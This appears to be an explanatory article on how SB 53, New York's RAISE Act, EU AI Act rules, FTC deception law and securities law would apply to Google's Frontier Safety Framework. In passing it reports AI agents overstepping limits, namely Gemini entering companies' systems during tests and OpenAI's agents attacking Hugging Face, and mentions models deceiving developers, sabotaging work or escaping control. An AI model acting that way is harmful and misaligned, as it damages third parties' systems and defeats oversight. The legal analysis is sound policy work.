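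The words "comply with" make the biggest legal difference. Before 2026, someone who caught Google ignoring the Framework could only complain in public. Now the state's Attorney General, and nobody else, can ask a court to impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

Amendments to the bill reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $350 billion in 2024, or $1 million roughly every 90 seconds, so a single penalty would hardly hurt it. The law doesn't define a single violation, so breaking the same rule at ten releases might count as ten violations.

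SB 53 also bars a large developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it carries out its framework. The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. If Google honestly misread its own release condition and then reported that it had complied, it might have a defence for the report, but the law has no similar exception for releasing the model.

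Several other duties fill gaps in the Framework:

- **Release reports.** A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of how far outsiders took part, no later than the release of a new frontier model.
- **Internal use.** It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.
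- **Incidents.** It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- **Changes.** If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- **Staff.** It must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report violations, and must not retaliate against them.

The first duty would have settled much of the argument over the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so Google might have relied on its "experimental" label, though that would have been hard to defend for a model that anyone could use for free.

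Under the incident rule, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, amounts to a catastrophe, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Google therefore probably had no duty under this rule to report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during tests.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

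### Is the Framework the document that California means?

The Framework is probably the document Google publishes to comply with SB 53, though Google doesn't say so in version 3.1. The GovAI analyst who reviewed that version noted that Google kept one framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate ones for legal purposes. Google also links to Anthropic's SB 53 document in the Framework's first footnote.

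Several of the additions in version 3.1 closely match the ten topics that SB 53 requires a framework to cover. One topic is how a company decides that a model has been "substantially modified", and Google now determines "whether a substantial modification has been made". Another is protecting weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Google added unauthorised modification to its security goals and insiders to the attackers it wants to stop. The law also requires governance practices "to ensure implementation", and Google added a section on a governance structure "designed to ensure the robust implementation" of its processes.

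The law may also explain why Google changed "updated at least once a year" to "reviewed at least once a year". SB 53 requires a company to "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework every year, so the new wording commits Google only to what the law requires.

If the Framework is the legal document, Google may owe the public better explanations of its edits. Version 3.1 came out after SB 53 took effect, so the duty to justify material changes applied. Google gave a reason for adding Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), but none for deleting "for example" from its conditions for accepting risk. It is debatable whether that deletion was "material", but it was more than stylistic because the phrase determined whether the listed conditions were examples or requirements.

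There is a further complication, because the law covers less ground than the Framework. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

1. A model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
2. A model carries out a cyber attack, or commits an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
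3. A model escapes its developer's or user's control.

Google's cyber Critical Capability Level (CCL) mainly covers help to human attackers, and its harmful manipulation CCL covers changing people's beliefs and behaviour. Neither fits the list well. Google could argue that its rules for those dangers are voluntary additions, and that its legal duty to comply covers only the parts about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could answer that Google published one document and has to follow all of it, and the statute doesn't settle the point.

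The threshold of 10^26 calculations creates a similar gap. If Google trained a very capable model efficiently enough to stay below it, the model would not be a "frontier model" under SB 53, even if Google treated it as one under the Framework.

### OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous"

The first public test of SB 53 concerned a disputed condition in OpenAI's framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the watchdog group the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required.

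The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cyber risk. According to the Midas Project, that rating alone triggered extra safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it had high cyber ability "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model did not have both. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report.

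OpenAI may have always meant the rule that way, but it invited suspicion by explaining an unclear rule on the day it needed the generous reading. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the documents were unambiguous. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute measures, so even its own reading depended partly on judgment. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

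Google's Framework would produce fewer disputes of this kind because Google more often openly reserves the decision for itself, with words such as "as appropriate" or "we believe". A court can work out the meaning of an ambiguous rule. But under version 3.1, for example, whether an improved model needs a full reassessment depends partly on what Google believes about the risk. A court could examine whether Google really held that belief, but it would have a harder time finding that Google had misread its own rule.

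### What is California suing OpenAI for?

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a cyber attack that its AI agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Its title page does not cite SB 53.

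OpenAI's own statements still matter to the case. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The allegations are broad enough to include OpenAI's safety framework, but the complaint's introduction doesn't name it and relies on a wider set of promises.

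The unfair competition law is probably a sensible choice for the state. It covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, so the state can rely on blog posts and public statements as well as a formal policy. Penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but they can add up when a company makes a misleading statement to many people. The state can also ask the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which would matter far more to the company than a $1 million fine.

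A similar case against Google would need a similar assurance, and version 3.1 contains one. Google writes that its approach to testing lets it "ensure that any significant or severe risk is properly identified and mitigated". This is a much stronger claim than any in its release rules. If a model caused serious harm through a danger Google had missed, a lawyer would probably quote that sentence before the more cautious ones about alert thresholds.

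The case also shows how hard it can be to get the evidence. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Many of the Framework's undertakings can be checked only against internal records, such as the date Google's governance function approved a release. The Attorney General can demand those records but may struggle to get them.

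Google is already a defendant in another case under the same law. In *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other organisations seek a court order, rather than damages, against Google and four other AI companies. The incidents they describe at the start of the complaint involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they may find it harder to show what Google did wrong. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property.

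### The European code asks for things that version 3.1 leaves out

In Europe, Google's main duties come from the AI Act, which requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the code, and the European Commission lists it as a signatory.

In the code, companies "commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Google has signed the code, although it avoids the verb "commit" throughout its own Framework.

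METR, the research organisation that compared the companies' policies, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the code. The sample gives a good idea of what the code expects, though METR warns that it might not fully comply.

| What the code expects of a framework | What Google publishes in version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Points in development that trigger lighter tests, with reasons for choosing them | Lighter checks after post-training runs; no reasons |
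| Levels of risk, and the safeguards for each | Capability levels, a process for adding safeguards, and a recommended security level for each CCL |
| Estimates of when models will reach higher levels | None |
| Who is responsible for managing risk | Responsibilities allocated "across all levels of the organization"; no names |
| How the company will update the framework | A review at least once a year |

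Google dropped its intention to forecast when models would reach CCLs after version 1.0, but it agreed to make similar estimates for a regulator when it signed the code, as the third row shows.

Google may well have made them. Under the code, a company gives its full framework to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only where necessary, so Google could have a longer document that the public has never seen. If so, the published Framework is a poor guide to whether Google is meeting its European duties, and the AI Office may be able to check things that outside critics can't.

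METR's sample also shows how much more specific a framework can be about timing. It calls for lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, whereas Google's old interval was a sixfold increase. For the most capable models on the market, it calls for a full assessment at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. The doubling is METR's own suggestion; under the code, companies choose their own trigger points but are expected to justify them.

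### Google borrowed the code's vocabulary

In version 3.1, Google uses the term "severe risk" rather than "systemic risk", but much of the vocabulary around it is European. Version 3.0 came out about ten weeks after the code and introduced "harmful manipulation", one of the code's four main risks. Google also began to write about "post-market monitoring" and "risk acceptance criteria". In version 3.1, it renamed the section on those criteria "Risk Acceptance Determination", the code's term.

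The code may also be part of the reason for the new security level. It asks companies to set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state outside attackers, and Google describes Security Level 2+ as protection against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". Google also lists two of the code's suggested measures, background checks and checks for tampering in training data. In its change log, Google gives protection against such attackers as the purpose of the new level, and in its tables it gives reasons for not going higher, such as harm to innovation.

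When the Framework borrows a term from the code, the code's definition may apply too. That could matter for "state-of-the-art", the vague standard that Google claims for its security in version 3.1. METR quotes the code's definition of the term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Google doesn't adopt that definition in the Framework, but it would struggle to convince a European regulator that it had meant something much weaker. However, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the code lets companies use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out systemic risk.

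The code differs most from SB 53 in what happens when a risk is too high. A signatory agrees to go ahead with developing or releasing a model only if it finds the systemic risk acceptable. Google still makes that finding initially, but it has this duty whether or not the Framework mentions a pause.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. These powers let it demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Alphabet would be more than $10 billion. The Commission would impose them for breaking the AI Act, and it can fine a company that has signed the code. A company that signs the code and then ignores it loses its easiest way of showing that it complied with the Act.

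### Google has broken a "we will" before

American regulators held companies to their published promises long before AI laws existed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any "deceptive" business practice. In general, it looks for a statement likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

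The FTC used this power against Google in 2011. The year before, Google had launched a social network called Buzz inside Gmail, using information that people had given it for email. For many users, the launch made public a list of the people they emailed most. If Google used information for a new purpose, its privacy policy had said, "we will ask for your consent prior to such use". The FTC alleged that Google hadn't asked, and that the promise was therefore deceptive.

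Google settled without admitting to breaking the law. It agreed to set up a privacy programme and accept independent audits for 20 years. In 2012, it paid $22.5 million over a charge that it had violated the settlement by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. This sequence is typical because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception but can fine it for breaking the resulting order.

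The sentence about consent had a clear trigger and a clear action, and an outsider could see that Google hadn't taken the action. The FTC would have had a much weaker case if the sentence had read "Where appropriate, we may ask for your consent." The release condition in the Framework has the same structure as the original consent sentence.

The comparison is limited because the privacy policy was about users' own information, whereas few people read a 20-page document on severe risks before choosing Gemini. Google could argue that nothing in the Framework affects an ordinary customer's choice. That argument would be weaker for a bank or hospital that had asked about safety before signing a contract. A regulator can also look for misleading statements in Google's announcements, where the argument might be weaker too, because more people read them and they tend to leave out the PDFs' qualifiers.

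States have similar powers. After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of attorneys general told OpenAI in a letter that it might have broken consumer protection laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Shareholders would find it harder

Investors can sue a company if its false statement cost them money, but they have to show that the statement was important to investors and that the company was at least reckless in making it. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on statements of values.

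The leading example in the federal appeals court that covers California is a 2017 case about Hewlett-Packard. The company had promoted its code of ethics, and its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned after breaking it. Shareholders sued and lost. The court called such a code "inherently aspirational" and found that publishing one did not amount to claiming that everyone followed it. It also noted that regulators required companies to disclose their ethics codes, which made it less plausible that investors had read a special promise into Hewlett-Packard's.

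Google could use the same reasoning, since California's SB 53 now requires it to publish a safety framework. But the law also requires Google to comply with that framework, so investors have more reason to assume that it does. Much of the Framework is also more concrete than a code of ethics. "We conduct a risk assessment for the first external deployment" describes a procedure that a company either carries out or doesn't.

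Even a warning that something "may" happen can expose a company to a lawsuit. In 2021, the same court allowed part of a case against Alphabet to continue. Alphabet had warned investors that it might have problems with users' data, and allegedly left the warning unchanged after discovering a flaw in its Google+ network that had exposed such data. The court found that describing a risk as hypothetical can be misleading when it has already happened. It rejected the claims about Alphabet's vaguer statements.

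The ruling suggests that soft verbs give only limited protection. If Google already knew that a model had reached a CCL, telling investors only that future models "may" reach one would be risky.

### Four sentences in front of a regulator

The table shows how these laws would apply to the four Framework undertakings that earlier sections followed from version to version. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 had lapsed before SB 53 took effect, so the first two entries under California's law are hypothetical.

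| Undertaking | SB 53 | EU rules | Deception law | Securities law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0: aim to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute | Google would only have to try | Google must choose and justify its own trigger points | Weak, unless Google never meant to try | Very weak |
| 2.0: a response plan "may involve" a pause | Nothing to break | A separate duty not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable | Weak, unless Google had already ruled out a pause | Very weak |
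| 3.0: release "only after" approval | Strong | The same separate duty | Strong, if customers relied on it | Possible, if the truth caused losses |
| 3.1: a recommended security level | Weak for the level itself | A separate duty to set and meet a security goal | Weak for the level, stronger for "state-of-the-art" | Weak |

A stated aim still has some legal weight. If Google had missed the sixfold mark by a few weeks because a test broke, it could have shown that it was still aiming to meet the mark. But if nobody at Google had ever planned to test on that schedule, the statement would have been false from the start. To prove that, a regulator would need internal emails or a witness, because a missed test alone is consistent with either explanation.

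The release condition is the easiest to enforce. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, had reached the CBRN CCL, and Google had released it on 2 March 2026 and approved its safety case on 9 March. Version 3.0 and SB 53 were both in force. The Attorney General would need little more than those two dates to show that Google had failed to comply with its own framework. If Heron had instead reached only the cyber CCL, Google could also argue that helping human hackers is not on the law's list of catastrophic risks.

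The case becomes much harder if Google decides that Heron hasn't reached a CCL, because then it needs no approval. The Attorney General would have to show that the decision was wrong, or that Google didn't make it honestly. Google admits that such decisions are partly subjective, and experts can disagree about test results. A court would probably hesitate to replace Google's technical judgment with its own unless the evidence strongly favored one side.

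The security recommendation states a clear level but doesn't require Google to meet it. A lawyer would have a stronger case under the alternative test in version 3.1. If Google had fallen short of the recommended level, the Attorney General could ask for the record of its judgment that the security was adequate anyway. A short memo would probably end the case, but if Google had never made that judgment, it would have broken its own rule.

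### Does the law reward vague wording?

Requiring companies to follow their own rules seems to punish those that write strict ones and encourage vaguer wording. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test "regularly". Both test four times in a year, on the same dates, and each test is a week past the first company's deadline. The first company has broken its framework four times and could owe up to $4 million under SB 53, while the second owes nothing.

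Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law to Nolan in similar terms. A company basically has to adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about it, and it can change the plan when it needs to. He meant that breaking a law this easy to follow would be embarrassing. But because companies write their own plans, it is also tempting for them to write plans that can't be broken.

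SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so Google could weaken its release condition on 1 June, launch a model under the new rule on 10 June, and publish the new text at the end of the month. Its report at launch would have to summarise the steps it took under the framework, which might reveal the change. Still, it would have been better to require companies to publish changes before relying on them.

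The law provides some protection against empty drafting. A company can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant document", so a framework that skipped one of the ten topics would be a violation. But the law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each topic. Google can cover the use of outside assessors by writing that it "may engage" them where appropriate. This is vague, but it would be hard to argue that Google had omitted the topic.

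Google's edits since the law took effect give the argument mixed support. The best evidence for it is the change to the yearly update requirement. Under version 3.0, a year without a new version would have broken Google's own rule, and since January 2026 that could have meant a penalty. Google removed that risk by changing the verb to "reviewed", but the edit also fixed a contradiction in the text, so legal caution may not have been the only motive. Two other choices count against the argument. Google kept "only after" in the release condition, and it deleted "for example" from its conditions for accepting risk, which made them easier to enforce.

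The size of the fine may be part of the reason. A company as rich as Google has little incentive to rewrite a policy to avoid a $1 million penalty, although it may care a good deal about a public finding that it broke its safety rules. Larger fines would make companies more careful to comply, but would also give them more incentive to use vague words like "regularly" in their commitments.

The European approach handles the problem better because fewer of a company's duties depend on what its own framework says. A company that signs the code needs trigger points and risk estimates even if its framework leaves them out, and a regulator can ask to see its reasons. But most of this happens in private. California could get some of the same benefit in public by requiring frameworks to state a few specifics, such as the longest time a developer will go without testing its most capable model. Companies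 would still choose the interval, but they could no longer just write "regularly".
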